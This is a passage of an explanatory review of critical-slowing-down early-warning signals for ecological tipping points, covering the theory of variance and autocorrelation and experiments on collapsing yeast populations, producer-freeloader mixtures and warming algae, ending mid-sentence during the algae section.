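# Experimental tests of critical-slowing-down warnings in lakes and laboratory populations

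## What a tipping point is and why recovery slows near one

A tipping point is a level of outside pressure beyond which a system shifts to a different state. Shallow lakes are a standard example in ecology. The same lake can be clear and full of rooted plants or murky with algae, and a slow build-up of nutrients can turn it from clear to murky. Ecologists call a large, lasting change in how an ecosystem is organised a regime shift, whether or not a tipping point caused it.

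Such changes are hard to foresee. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) points out that the state of a system may barely change before the tipping point, and that ecological models are rarely accurate enough to locate the threshold in advance. The review collects the case for watching the system's fluctuations instead. In theory, a system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect known as critical slowing down. Its fluctuations should therefore grow larger and last longer before it shifts, which might give a warning even to someone who doesn't understand the system in detail. Since about 2010, ecologists have tested this idea by pushing yeast, water fleas, cyanobacteria, protists and whole lakes towards collapse or change while tracking their fluctuations.

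### Stable and unstable states

A population is at a steady state when births equal losses. The state is stable if small departures from it die away, and unstable if they grow. The usual picture is a ball in a hilly landscape, where valleys are stable states and hilltops are unstable ones. Le Penru, Bury and colleagues (2025) call this picture "ball and cup" in *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points*. Nobody sees a real system stay on a hilltop for long, but hilltops matter because they separate one valley from the next.

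A valley's recovery rate is how fast the ball rolls back after a small push, and its basin size is the largest push the ball can take without ending up in another valley. Ecologists have used the word "resilience" for both. Wagener (2013), in *Regime shifts*, uses it only for basin size and calls the speed of return "stability", so readers have to check which property each study measured.

A harvested population shows how a stable state can disappear. Scheffer and colleagues use a model in which abundance x grows at the rate x(1 − x/10) and people remove cx²/(x² + 1). When the population is large, the catch levels off at about c because harvesters can handle only so much. At c = 2, the model has a stable population of 7.3 and an unstable state at 2.0, and any population above 2.0 returns to 7.3. At c = 2.6, the stable population is still 5.0, but the unstable state has risen to 4.6, so a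 modest loss would now cause a collapse. The recovery rate has dropped from 0.47 to 0.04. At c ≈ 2.604, the two states meet and vanish, and the population crashes to 0.44. This is a fold bifurcation, which many papers call a saddle-node. The population climbs back only after c falls below about 1.79. This gap between the point of collapse and the point of recovery is called hysteresis.

If the harvesters instead always take a fixed proportion B of the population, with the rest of the model unchanged, the catch is Bx, the stable population is 10(1 − B) and the recovery rate is 1 − B. Both the stable population and the recovery rate fall to zero as B approaches 1. Extinction is an unstable state while B is below 1, because a few survivors can rebuild the population, and it becomes stable at B = 1. This change is called a transcritical bifurcation. The population shrinks to zero without a jump,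 and easing the harvest lets any survivors recover.

Recovery slows in both cases, but the populations differ greatly in size when it does. When the recovery rate has fallen to 0.04, the population facing a fold is still at 5.0, half of what the habitat could support. The population facing a transcritical threshold is at 0.4, and anyone counting it can see that it is nearly gone. A statistical warning is therefore much more useful near a fold, but an observer cannot tell from slow recovery alone which threshold the population is approaching. That requires separate evidence about the unstable state, so it matters that one group working with yeast measured that state directly.

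### Why recovery slows

Recovery slows near a tipping point because small disturbances shrink on one side of the threshold and grow on the other. Exactly at the threshold they do neither, so the recovery rate is zero. If the recovery rate varies continuously with the outside pressure, it must decline towards zero as the system approaches the threshold. Van Nes and Scheffer give this argument in *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator* (2007) and credit the general proof to Wissel (1984). Physicists already knew the effect from magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. Wissel applied it to ecology and proposed testing it with harvesting experiments, and preliminary ones on rotifers, which are microscopic aquatic animals, agreed well with the theory.

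Recovery also slows near thresholds other than folds. Van Nes and Scheffer studied six ecological models, three with a fold and three with a transcritical threshold, and they note that slowing also occurs where a steady population starts to cycle. It can also occur without a threshold, where a system becomes very sensitive to conditions over some range. Slow recovery is therefore a sign of weakening stability in general, and a sudden collapse is only one possible outcome.

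The kind of threshold determines how early the slowing shows. With the proportional catch, the recovery rate falls in a straight line as harvest rises. Near a fold, it falls with the square root of the remaining distance, so it drops fastest just before the fold. In the model above, the harvest at c = 2 is three quarters of the way to the fold, but the recovery rate is still about 60% of its value at c = 1.

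### From slow recovery to larger fluctuations

Disturbing a lake on purpose, again and again, is seldom practical. But weather, births and deaths disturb every population anyway, and the record of its fluctuations carries the same information. The simplest model of such a record is

x(t+1) = λx(t) + noise,

where x is the deviation from the stable state, the noise is a fresh random shock at each step with variance σ², and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Leave out the noise and a deviation of 1 becomes λ, then λ², and so on. Each step removes the fraction 1 − λ, and that is the recovery rate. The return time is the number of steps a deviation takes to shrink to 1/e, or about 37%, of its starting size. Setting λ^T = 1/e gives T = −1/ln λ.

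With noise included, the deviations keep fluctuating, but their variance settles to a constant, V. Each new shock has variance σ² and is independent of the current deviation, so the variances add: V = λ²V + σ², which rearranges to V = σ²/(1 − λ²). The lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between each measurement and the one before it. To find it, we multiply x(t+1) = λx(t) + noise by x(t) and average. The noise term averages to zero, leaving a covariance of λV, and dividing by V gives λ. The quantity that governs recovery can therefore be estimated from a record of the system without deliberately disturbing it.

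| λ, the lag-1 autocorrelation | Recovery rate | Variance, as a multiple of σ² | Return time, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 50 | 99.5 |

Between the last two rows, the autocorrelation rises by only 0.09, which is hard to detect, while the variance grows almost tenfold. But variance depends on σ² as well as on λ. The main reason to monitor both is that a run of stormy years can double σ², and with it the variance, without moving the population closer to a threshold or changing its autocorrelation.

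Many ecologists report the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, instead of the variance. It allows comparison between large and small populations, but in experiments on declining populations it can rise even when recovery has not slowed. If the mean halves and the fluctuations stay the same size, the coefficient doubles.

This pattern has an exception in populations that overshoot, where a high count tends to produce a low one at the next step. Their λ is negative, and Wagener shows that they can lose stability as λ approaches −1. The variance still rises sharply, but the autocorrelation falls.

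### What measurement error does

Researchers estimate the amount of algae in a lake from samples, so each measurement contains some error. Suppose these errors are independent and have variance s². They raise the measured variance from V to V + s². Because they are independent, they don't change the covariance between successive measurements, which is λV. The measured autocorrelation is therefore λV/(V + s²), which is always lower than λ.

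If σ² = 1 and s² = 2, the true variance roughly quadruples as λ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, but the measured variance only about doubles, from 3.3 to 7.3. The measured autocorrelation rises from 0.2 to 0.65. Both indicators still rise, but they start from the wrong values. Measurement error that changes during the record is more misleading. If λ stays at 0.9 while the error variance grows from zero to equal the true variance, the measured variance doubles and the measured autocorrelation halves from 0.9 to 0.45, although the population's stability has not changed. This could easily happen in a shrinking population, where each sample catches fewer individuals and chance affects the count more.

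### Many populations at once, or one over time

The variance in the formula is taken across many copies of the same system. A laboratory can approximate this with, for example, fifty flasks under identical conditions. The variance among the flasks on a given day is then an ensemble statistic, as is the correlation across flasks between that day's densities and the previous day's. A lake manager has only one lake and must calculate statistics over a rolling window of its most recent data, assuming that λ stayed roughly constant within the window. The choice of window length can determine whether a warning appears.

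Estimates from a single record and from an ensemble of flasks can differ sharply in precision. Successive measurements of a slow system are strongly correlated, so each adds little information. By the standard formula for this model, 100 consecutive measurements at λ = 0.5 estimate the variance about as precisely as 60 independent flasks would. At λ = 0.9 they are worth about 10 flasks, and at λ = 0.99 about one. A single record is therefore least informative when the warning should be strongest. *A mathematical framework for critical transitions* (2011) similarly reports that in simulated records, the autocorrelation along a single path fluctuates so rapidly that it is hard to interpret. But permanent differences between the flasks in an ensemble, such as some being a little richer than others, inflate both the variance and the correlation, however quickly the system recovers.

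### Lopsided fluctuations and slow ones

Researchers also watch two other features of the fluctuations. The first is skewness, which measures how lopsided their distribution is. Near a fold, the unstable state approaches the stable state from one side, and the pull back towards the stable state is weaker on that side. The system therefore spends longer there, and the distribution grows a tail in that direction. The tail comes from the curvature of the landscape, which the straight-line model above leaves out, and Scheffer and colleagues stress that it does not come from critical slowing down. Skewness goes up or down depending on whether the other state lies above or below; for a population facing collapse, the tail should point towards low numbers.

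The other feature is a shift of variance towards low frequencies, or "reddening". Slow and fast fluctuations each contribute part of a record's variance. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* (2016), a study of financial crashes, gives the contribution at frequency ω in the continuous-time version of the model as proportional to σ²/(α² + ω²), where α is the recovery rate. Halving α quadruples the contribution of the slowest fluctuations but hardly changes that of fluctuations much faster than α. Stronger environmental disturbances raise σ², which increases the contribution at every frequency by the same factor.

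### When the theory applies

All of this rests on conditions, and an experiment can fail to find a warning because it broke one of them.

The driver, the outside condition that pushes the system, has to change slowly compared with the system's own recovery. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, state that the random shocks must be much faster than the system, and the system much faster than the driver. This ordering has to break down close to the threshold, because the system's return time goes to infinity. At λ = 0.99, the system needs about 100 steps to settle, so a driver that changes appreciably in 100 steps is too fast.

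The noise has to be small compared with the basin. Otherwise a large shock, or several moderate ones in a row, can push the system out before it reaches the threshold. In one of Wagener's simulations with strong noise, the autocorrelation rose, and extrapolating the rise put the shift at about step 2,500, but the system left the basin at about step 2,150.

Sampling has to be frequent enough to catch the recovery. If deviations shrink by 10% a day, the autocorrelation between successive measurements is 0.90 for daily sampling, about 0.35 for sampling every ten days, and about 0.04 for monthly sampling. A change in autocorrelation is therefore meaningful only if the sampling interval stays the same. Existing data can be a problem because many monitoring programmes deliberately space their samples to avoid autocorrelation, as Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) note in *Methods for detecting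 early warnings of critical transitions in time series*.

Finally, the system has to be near a stable state, and that state has to be the one losing stability, which rules out populations that fluctuate chaotically. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, describe a model food chain of three species in which a small increase in environmental randomness wipes out the top predator, with no change in variance or skewness beforehand. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, discuss models in which the basin narrows without flattening, so recovery speeds up as the system approaches the tipping point, and both variance and autocorrelation fall.

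Even when these conditions are met, a researcher can measure the wrong variable. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show that if the measured quantity mixes a part of the system that is losing stability with a part that is not, the stable part adds a constant to the variance and hides the rise until very near the threshold. When two species interact, the autocorrelation of either one alone is generally a poor guide, according to *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013), although the variance of each still grows without limit. False alarms are also possible. Shocks that are correlated over time and whose character changes can raise both variance and autocorrelation in a system with no tipping point, according to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026). A rise in both indicators is therefore weaker evidence of an approaching tipping point than it would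 be in the simple model.

### What an experiment adds to the historical record

Before the experiments, most of the evidence came from models and past climate changes. Carpenter and Brock (2006), in *Rising variance*, simulated a lake filling with nutrients and found that the standard deviation of its phosphorus could signal the shift about a decade ahead, even with noisy inputs. Scheffer and colleagues cited evidence from a real system, an analysis of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. Autocorrelation rose significantly before all eight.

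Eight out of eight is weaker evidence than it sounds, because explanations of past climate shifts are hard to test. Wagener estimated λ along an Antarctic ice-core record of the warming that ended the last glaciation. The estimates rose slowly, and a standard trend test found a clear rise. But successive estimates shared most of their data, which makes such a test too easy to pass. Once he drew the error bars, the rise looked slight, and with a shorter window it turned into an oscillation. He thought a random shock, without a fold, had probably ended the glaciation. Researchers can't rerun the ice age to check, and they have no second Earth with a stable climate to show how often autocorrelation rises by chance. They also picked these stretches of record because each ended in an abrupt change.

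An experimenter can address each of these problems. She changes the driver herself, so the cause is known. She also keeps other populations under constant conditions, and if their variance rises too, the warning was false. She can establish that the transition occurred and sometimes measure exactly where the threshold lies. Dakos and colleagues say this is ambiguous in real-world data, so they compared their methods on simulated records. Microbes suit these experiments especially well. In a commentary on the yeast study, *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, the physicist Mehran Kardar notes that microbes reproduce fast and that one laboratory can follow many replicate populations at once, and so see how much an indicator varies between identical cases. He also notes that a flask lacks the fluctuating environment and many interacting species of a natural ecosystem.

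## Yeast populations with a measured tipping point

By 2012, ecologists had looked for critical slowing down in laboratory water fleas and cyanobacteria, but nobody had directly measured the thresholds in those experiments. Lei Dai, Daan Vorselen, Kirill Korolev and Jeff Gore built a yeast system with a measurable threshold in Gore's physics laboratory at MIT. Kardar's commentary discusses their paper, *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point Leading to Population Collapse* (2012). They first located a fold, then tested whether fluctuations grew as populations approached it. Stephen Carpenter, an ecologist known for experiments on whole lakes, considered doing both the study's biggest contribution, as Trafton (2012) reported in *From yeast, researchers learn how populations collapse*. He said that in many systems you can cross a threshold without knowing exactly where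 it is.

### Why sparse populations die out

Yeast prefers the simple sugars glucose and fructose. If it has only sucrose (table sugar), it must first break it down with an enzyme called invertase, which works outside the cell membrane. A cell captures only about 1% of the sugar it releases this way, according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, and the rest drifts away to its neighbours. A cell in a crowd therefore lives mostly on sugar that other cells released, while an isolated cell loses nearly all the sugar it makes. In 2% sucrose, sparse populations grew at 0.318 per hour and denser ones at 0.472. At very high densities, growth slows again because the cells compete for food. Ecologists call slower growth at low density an Allee effect, and a strong Allee effect if small populations shrink.

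Each yeast population grew for 23 hours in a well holding 200 microlitres of liquid. The researchers then estimated its density from the amount of light it blocked and moved a small fraction of it into fresh medium. At a dilution factor of 750, they kept one part in 750. Dilution was the driver in this study, and it acted as a death rate that the researchers could set. Populations that grew too slowly to replace the discarded cells eventually went extinct.

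A rough calculation shows why the starting density matters. The cells need about three hours after each transfer before they start to grow, which leaves 20 hours for growth. At 0.318 per hour, a sparse population multiplies by e^(0.318 × 20), or about 580. If the researchers dilute it 250-fold, it more than doubles each day. If they dilute it 750-fold, it loses about a quarter of its cells each day and dies out, whereas a denser population grows fast enough to make up the loss. The result is very sensitive to the growth rate, and a rate 5% lower would give about 420 instead of 580. That fits the experiment better, because every population survived at a dilution factor of 250, but the sparsest ones went extinct at 500.

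### Finding the stable and unstable densities

Dai and colleagues found the steady states at a given dilution factor by starting populations at a wide range of densities and following them for several days. They divided each day's density by the previous day's and plotted this ratio, which is above 1 when a population grows, against the previous day's density. At a dilution factor of 750, the ratio was below 1 for sparse populations, rose above 1 at intermediate densities and fell back to 1 at high densities.

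The curve therefore crossed 1 twice. The upper crossing is the stable density, and nearby populations move towards it from above or below. The lower crossing is the unstable density, the hilltop in the ball-and-cup picture. A population slightly above it grows away from it, and one slightly below it shrinks to nothing. Of the replicates that started close to the unstable density, some survived and others went extinct.

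The stable density is easy to estimate by averaging wells that have settled there. No well settles at the unstable density, so the group had to fit a curve to the growth ratios on either side of it. In *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015) report that they left the sparsest populations out of the fit because density readings became inaccurate below about 500 cells per microlitre.

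The group repeated the procedure at eight dilution factors and plotted the stable and unstable densities against dilution, which gave a measured bifurcation diagram. As dilution increased, the stable density fell and the unstable one rose until they met at a dilution factor of about 1,600. Beyond that, every population collapsed. The two highest dilution factors tested were 1,400 and 1,600, so the exact tipping point is uncertain. A simple model, with slow growth at low density and faster growth at higher density, fitted both branches, and its parameters agreed well with values the group had measured in separate experiments.

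The same growth data give λ directly. On a plot of tomorrow's density against today's, λ is the slope of the curve at the stable density, and it reaches 1 where the stable and unstable densities merge.

### Surviving a large shock

The distance between the two densities is the basin size. To test whether it shrank, Dai and colleagues grew populations at dilution factors of 250, 500, 750 and 825. They let the populations settle for four days, then exposed them to 30 grams of added salt per litre for one day. Populations at the low dilution factors recovered, but those at the higher ones fell below the unstable density and went extinct.

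Even the highest of these dilution factors is only about halfway to the fold. In the fluctuation test, variability began to rise substantially only at a dilution factor of around 1,000, so one bad day could kill a population before its fluctuations had grown much. This is a serious limitation for a manager who worries mainly about rare large shocks, such as severe droughts, and who would find the bifurcation diagram more useful than the warning signals.

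### Fluctuations at eight fixed dilution factors

For the main test, the group held populations at dilution factors of 250, 500, 750, 1,000, 1,133, 1,266, 1,400 and 1,600, with between 46 and 70 replicates at each. They waited for the populations to settle, then recorded densities for five days. They subtracted each day's average across the replicates from that day's densities, which removes any disturbance that affected all replicates equally, such as a slightly warm incubator.

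| Indicator | Change as dilution increased | Dilution factor where a marked rise began |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | More than fourfold increase | About 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | More than doubled | About 1,000 |
| Autocorrelation time | From under 2 days to over a week | About 1,200 |
| Skewness | No systematic change | None |

The coefficient of variation had the largest increase, fourfold, but the standard deviation only slightly more than doubled. Roughly half of the increase in the coefficient of variation therefore came from the fall in average population size and doesn't measure recovery.

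The autocorrelation time, which is the return time estimated from the correlation between successive days (λ), is better evidence of slowing. An increase from two days to seven would mean that λ rose from about 0.61 to 0.87, which in the simple model would by itself multiply the standard deviation by 1.6. The return time actually rose from below two days to above seven, so slowing could account for most or all of the growth in the fluctuations.

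The researchers also measured recovery without using fluctuations, by fitting an exponential curve to populations returning to the stable density after starting away from it. The return times increased too, which stronger random shocks would not explain.

Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves (2023), in *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, reanalysed the published data to find how early each indicator would have given a statistically significant signal, using the lowest dilution factor as the baseline. Variance gave one at a dilution factor of 1,133, and entropy, another measure of how spread out the densities are, at 1,000. Autocorrelation fell, then rose sharply just before the fold, so someone relying on it alone would at first have thought the population was becoming more stable while it was moving towards collapse. Proverbio and colleagues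 suspect that the cells take up sugar on about the same timescale as the population density changes, which would violate the theory's assumptions, but they call for further experiments to check. They also combined entropy with the coefficient of variation and got a signal at 750. But they chose this combination because the coefficient had looked promising in the same data, so it needs testing on new populations.

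Skewness failed as a warning only partly because the samples were small. Simulations by Dai and colleagues showed that their samples could not reveal a change in skewness. Even with 50 independent populations, the standard error of a skewness estimate is about 0.35. But the expected tail towards low densities also appears only if the landscape flattens mainly on that side. In their model, both sides flattened as dilution increased, and the skewness shrank. More replicates would therefore have made the measurement more precise without producing the expected warning.

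### The excluded wells

The group excluded wells whose density consistently differed from the rest, presumably because of errors in the daily dilution. This was reasonable, because such errors could have produced rising indicators without any slowing. If a pipette always transfers slightly too much liquid into one well, that well differs permanently from its neighbours, which inflates the variance and the autocorrelation. The effect grows near the fold, where a small error in dilution changes the stable density more.

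But researchers can also strengthen a result by excluding data, even unintentionally. In their follow-up experiments, Dai, Korolev and Gore checked for this by repeating the calculations with all the wells included. The trends were similar and the increases were larger, so the exclusions had weakened the reported warnings, as one would expect if the omitted wells differed permanently from the rest.

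### Why fixed conditions are not a real-time warning

Each population was held at one dilution factor, so the driver stayed constant. If the indicators are higher at a dilution factor of 1,400 than at 750, the difference can't come from populations lagging behind a changing environment. Dai, Korolev and Gore compare the series of fixed conditions to an environment that deteriorates infinitely slowly.

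A manager watching a real population would have a much harder time estimating the variance, because she would have one population instead of 46. At a return time of one week, the simple model implies that she would need about 320 daily readings to match the precision of a single day's readings from 46 wells. Conditions would have to stay constant for most of a year while she took them, so the population would not be approaching collapse during that time.

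Changing conditions create further problems. When the group later increased dilution by 10% a day, each population was constantly falling towards a new, lower stable density, and the records were too short to remove this trend from each well separately. With a return time of one week, the dilution factor almost doubles before a population can settle. Dai, Vorselen and colleagues reported in a 2012 conference abstract, *Critical slowing down provides advance warning of population collapse*, that signals still preceded collapse under gradual deterioration, but how early they appeared depended on the environment and how fast it deteriorated. The group went on to change the sucrose or salt concentration instead of the dilution, and to link neighbouring populations by migration.

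The fixed-condition experiment also had no rule for when to raise an alarm. The researchers knew the dilution factor of every well, so they only had to put the results in order and check whether an indicator rose along the series. A manager has to decide whether today's variance is too high without knowing how close the system is to the tipping point. The yeast results show that a warning signal exists near a fold, but they don't give a false-alarm rate for someone trying to use it.

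### Adding cells that eat without helping

Gore told Trafton that one species in a test tube was the simplest case imaginable, and that his group wanted to add a second species or strain. In *Dynamics of a producer-freeloader ecosystem on the brink of collapse*, Chen, Sanchez and colleagues (2014) added yeast that lacked the invertase gene. These freeloaders eat the simple sugars that producers release, without the burden of making the enzyme. An earlier version of the study, *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse*, calls them parasites.

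Producers coexist with the freeloaders, which would starve without them, because each producer keeps about 1% of the glucose it makes. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* explains that this gives producers a growth advantage when they are rare. However, mixed populations are more vulnerable to stress. In an earlier experiment by Sanchez and Gore, described in MIT News' *Cheaters lessen colony survival under stress in yeast experiment*, all the pure producer populations survived a sudden increase in dilution, but only one of six mixed populations did.

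Chen and his co-authors grew about 20 replicate mixtures at each of six dilution factors for nine days, and counted the two strains separately by their fluorescent colours. The mixtures survived up to a dilution factor of about 2,000, whereas the pure populations had collapsed at about 1,600. But the mixtures grew for half an hour longer each day, enough at these growth rates to increase a population by another 17 to 27%, so their higher limit doesn't mean that freeloaders made the yeast hardier.

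As dilution increased, the freeloaders became scarcer and the producers grew more numerous, peaking close to the tipping point. This happened because the producers' competitors declined faster than conditions worsened for the producers themselves. Anyone counting only producers would have thought the population was thriving.

The coefficient of variation still gave a warning, increasing sharply in both strains when measured across replicates on the last day. For the producers, this is more convincing than the equivalent result from 2012 because their average density was rising. A rising average by itself would lower the coefficient, so their fluctuations must have grown faster than the coefficient did.

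The two other signals failed. With relatively few replicates, neither the lag-1 autocorrelation of a single strain nor its return time increased significantly. Chen and colleagues traced both failures to the way the strains interact. A mixture that has been disturbed doesn't go straight back to its steady state. Plotted with producers on one axis and freeloaders on the other, it spirals in. Near the steady state, the deviations of the two strains follow

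(x, y) tomorrow = J × (x, y) today,

where x is the producers' deviation, y is the freeloaders' and J is a two-by-two table of numbers describing how each strain affects itself and the other. From J one can calculate two quantities: |λ|, the factor by which the spiral shrinks each day, and θ, the angle by which it turns. Critical slowing down means that |λ| approaches 1. At a dilution factor of 1,333, |λ| was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.11, and θ was 39 degrees, so a full turn took about nine days.

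This explains the weak autocorrelation. Near the tipping point, the autocorrelation of either strain approaches |λ| cos θ instead of |λ|. If θ stays at 39 degrees, the autocorrelation reaches only 0.78 at the tipping point, where a single species would reach 1. If θ changes as the system nears the tipping point, the autocorrelation can fall while the whole system is slowing down.

The return time failed as a warning because the researchers had fitted an exponential curve to the early part of the recovery. When a system spirals back to equilibrium, that part mainly reflects how fast it turns. Slowing appears in how quickly successive swings shrink, which takes several swings to measure. Each turn takes nine days, so the experiments, which lasted seven to fourteen days, were too short to detect it, even with more replicates.

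The warning signal reappeared when the researchers tracked both strains together. In a seven-day experiment with 30 replicates at each of eight dilution factors from 50 to 1,600, |λ| increased substantially as conditions worsened. *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* gives |λ| as 0.88 at 1,600, but this value is less certain than the trend because many of the noisy records there fitted a straight return better than a spiral. When the researchers forced every fit to be a spiral, the estimate fell to 0.80. These two values correspond to return times of about 8 and 4.5 days.

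The combined measure requires counts of every strongly interacting species, which few monitoring programmes have. Variance can be measured from one species, but if that species hardly takes part in the slow movement, the rise may stay hidden until collapse is very close. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, describe simple ecological models in which the most common signals fail to appear for this kind of reason. They note that the knowledge needed to choose a better variable is often available only after the collapse.

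## How the cause of decline changes the strength of the warning

In the fixed-condition experiments, yeast collapsed because the researchers discarded more cells each day. Wild populations decline for many reasons, and a warning that works for one cause might fail for another. In 2015, Dai and colleagues tested this by driving the same yeast to collapse in two ways, diluting some populations more and feeding others less.

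### Raising dilution and cutting sucrose

The first group spent four days at a dilution factor of 500. The researchers then raised the factor by 10% a day until it passed 2,500 on day 21, keeping sucrose at 2%. The second group started in 5% sucrose. From day 4, the researchers cut the concentration by 20% a day until it reached 0.05% on day 24, keeping the dilution factor at 500. Each group had its own controls in constant conditions.

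The researchers dated each collapse to the day when average density fell below half of the previous day's. This happened on day 16 in the first group, at a dilution factor of about 1,570, and on day 20 in the second, at about 0.11% sucrose. Both values are close to the thresholds of about 1,600 and 0.12% that the researchers found by mapping stable and unstable densities.

Dai and colleagues measured the trends before collapse with Kendall's tau. Across all pairs of days in a record, tau is the share in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower, so it runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. The coefficient of variation had a tau of 0.71 under rising dilution and 0.59 under falling sucrose, so the later value was higher in roughly 85% and 80% of pairs. Both trends were highly significant. For autocorrelation time, tau was only 0.27 under rising dilution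 and 0.09 under falling sucrose, and neither trend was significant. They nevertheless state in their abstract that both indicators increased before collapse in both environments.

The two statements are less contradictory than they look, because tau measures how consistently an indicator rises, not how far. If an indicator wandered without a trend for 12 days and then climbed steeply for three, its tau would be about 0.37, just short of significance in the usual test. Under rising dilution, autocorrelation time did increase substantially at least three days before the collapse. Autocorrelation time is also much harder to estimate than the coefficient of variation. With the researchers' 20 replicates, the estimate of a true autocorrelation of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.15, so a single day's estimate of the return time could easily be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.5 days. The standard error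 of the coefficient of variation is only about 16% of its value. The abstract's claim about autocorrelation is therefore plausible, but the trend test doesn't support it.

The difference between the two drivers is also hard to interpret because nobody can say whether 10% more dilution is a faster deterioration than 20% less sugar. To remove the effect of speed, the group held yeast at nine fixed sucrose concentrations, from 2% down to 0.16%, with 21 to 53 replicates at each, and compared the results with earlier ones at fixed dilution factors. Under these fixed conditions, both indicators rose before the fold with either driver. But the comparison still needed a common scale, since a population at 0.2% sucrose might be further from its threshold than one at a dilution factor of 1,400.

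### Recovery rate and basin size

Dai and colleagues used basin size, the number of cells per microlitre that a population can lose without dying out, to compare dilution with sucrose loss. For the same loss of basin size, the coefficient of variation and autocorrelation time both rose more under dilution than under sucrose loss.

Their explanation uses the picture of a ball in a valley, where basin size is the horizontal distance from the bottom to the hilltop and recovery rate depends on how sharply the bottom curves. One driver can flatten the bottom while leaving the hilltop far away. Recovery then slows and fluctuations grow, even though the population can still survive a large shock. Another driver can bring the hilltop closer while the bottom stays sharply curved. The population is then in danger, but it still recovers quickly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations give little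 warning.

Near the fold, the two properties both shrink with the square root of the remaining distance to it, so they stay proportional to each other. Further away, where a warning would be more useful, no general rule relates them.

The group directly measured how recovery rate relates to basin size, calculating the rate from the growth data as −ln λ, the inverse of the return time. As dilution rose, recovery slowed early, while the basin was still large. The same shrinkage of the basin came with less slowing when falling sucrose caused it. The group also tested salt as a third driver, at six concentrations up to 300 millimolar. Salt also led to a fold, and both its path and the rise in the coefficient of variation were between those for dilution and sucrose. The three drivers followed the predicted order, which is encouraging evidence for the explanation, though three is a small number.

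Their model of yeast growth helps to show why dilution gives the stronger signal. In the model, growth levels off at a carrying capacity, the highest density the food can support. Less sucrose lowers the carrying capacity, and probably slows growth at low density too. With the parameter values that Dai and colleagues list, the model gives these results:

| Dilution factor | Carrying capacity, cells per microlitre | Stable density | Basin size | Recovery rate, per day |
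|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 176,000 | 139,000 | 138,000 | 1.27 |
| 600 | 88,000 | 64,000 | 63,000 | 1.01 |
| 1,065 | 176,000 | 80,000 | 63,000 | 0.32 |

Halving the carrying capacity and raising the dilution factor to 1,065 both shrink the basin by a little over half. But the first slows recovery by only a fifth, while the second slows it by three quarters. If the random shocks stay the same size, the variance calculated from the theory's simple formula rises by about 6% in the first case and almost doubles in the second.

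The stable density also falls by more than half between the first row and the second, so a manager could see that something was wrong just by counting the cells. Part of the increase in the coefficient of variation under sucrose loss may therefore reflect the falling average.

### When two drivers move in opposite directions

If each driver links recovery rate and basin size differently, a combination of drivers could move the two in opposite directions. Dai and colleagues give the example of a wildlife population that keeps losing habitat while people kill fewer of the animals. They simulated an equivalent for yeast, lowering the carrying capacity from 176,000 to 52,800 and the dilution factor from 1,000 to 600 in 20 steps. With their parameters, basin size falls from about 80,000 to 34,000 cells per microlitre, while the recovery rate rises from 0.45 to 0.82 per day. An observer watching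 for slower recovery would conclude that the population was getting safer.

In many systems, recovery rate and basin size should be able to change in opposite directions. On a map with one driver along each axis, one set of lines can join conditions with equal recovery rates, as contour lines on a hiking map join places of equal height. A second set can join conditions with equal basin sizes. Wherever lines from the two sets cross, some combination of changes in the drivers lowers one quantity and raises the other. Close to the fold, the two sets run nearly parallel, so few combinations have this effect.

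Whether the simulated yeast is in more danger at the end of the path depends on the kind of shock. At the start, the model's stable density is about 92,000 and the unstable one 12,500, so the population can survive losing 86% of its cells. At the end, the densities are about 35,000 and 1,400, and it can survive losing 96%. A salt shock or drought that kills a fixed proportion of a population would therefore be less dangerous at the end, and the faster recovery would correctly indicate lower risk. The population is worse off only if it loses a fixed number of individuals, as under a hunting quota that nobody adjusts. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of the two densities may be the better measure when shocks are proportional, but they don't apply it to this simulation. The population also ends the path farther from the fold as measured by dilution. The dilution factor would have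 to rise by about 17% to cause collapse at the start and by about 44% at the end.

The researchers measured the paths for dilution, sucrose and salt in yeast one at a time, and changed two drivers at once only in the model. Their measurements include one condition with a large basin and slow recovery and another with a small basin and fast recovery. Moving a real yeast population from the first condition to the second would test the model's result directly.

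A still simpler model, in the paper's supplement, shows that a single driver could also make a population more vulnerable without slowing its recovery. A population x grows at the rate x(2β − 3αx). It settles at 2β/(3α), extinction is the unstable state, and the recovery rate is 2β. This is logistic growth, so doubling α halves the carrying capacity, and with it the basin, but leaves the recovery rate and the growth rate at low density unchanged. None of the three drivers tested in yeast behaved this way.

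### Warming algae

Heat can have the opposite effect, slowing growth while the carrying capacity stays about the same. In *Early warning signals detect critical impacts of experimental warming*, Jarvis, McCann and colleagues (2016) grew the green alga *Chlorella vulgaris* at 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35°C for 64 days, with three flasks at each temperature. About once a week they replaced 40% of each culture with fresh medium, then measured how fast the algae grew back.

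The growth rate at low density peaked at 20°C and, according to a curve fitted to the five temperatures, fell to zero at about 27°C. The carrying capacity did not change detectably between 15 and 25°C. All the cultures at 15, 20 and 25°C survived to the end, although one at 25°C began to decline rapidly around day 58. The cultures at 30°C were extinct by day 48 and those at 35°C by day 18.

The researchers put the measured growth rates into a standard population model, which showed slower recovery and higher autocorrelation as the temperature rose above 20°C. This was almost guaranteed. With a fixed carrying capacity K, the model is

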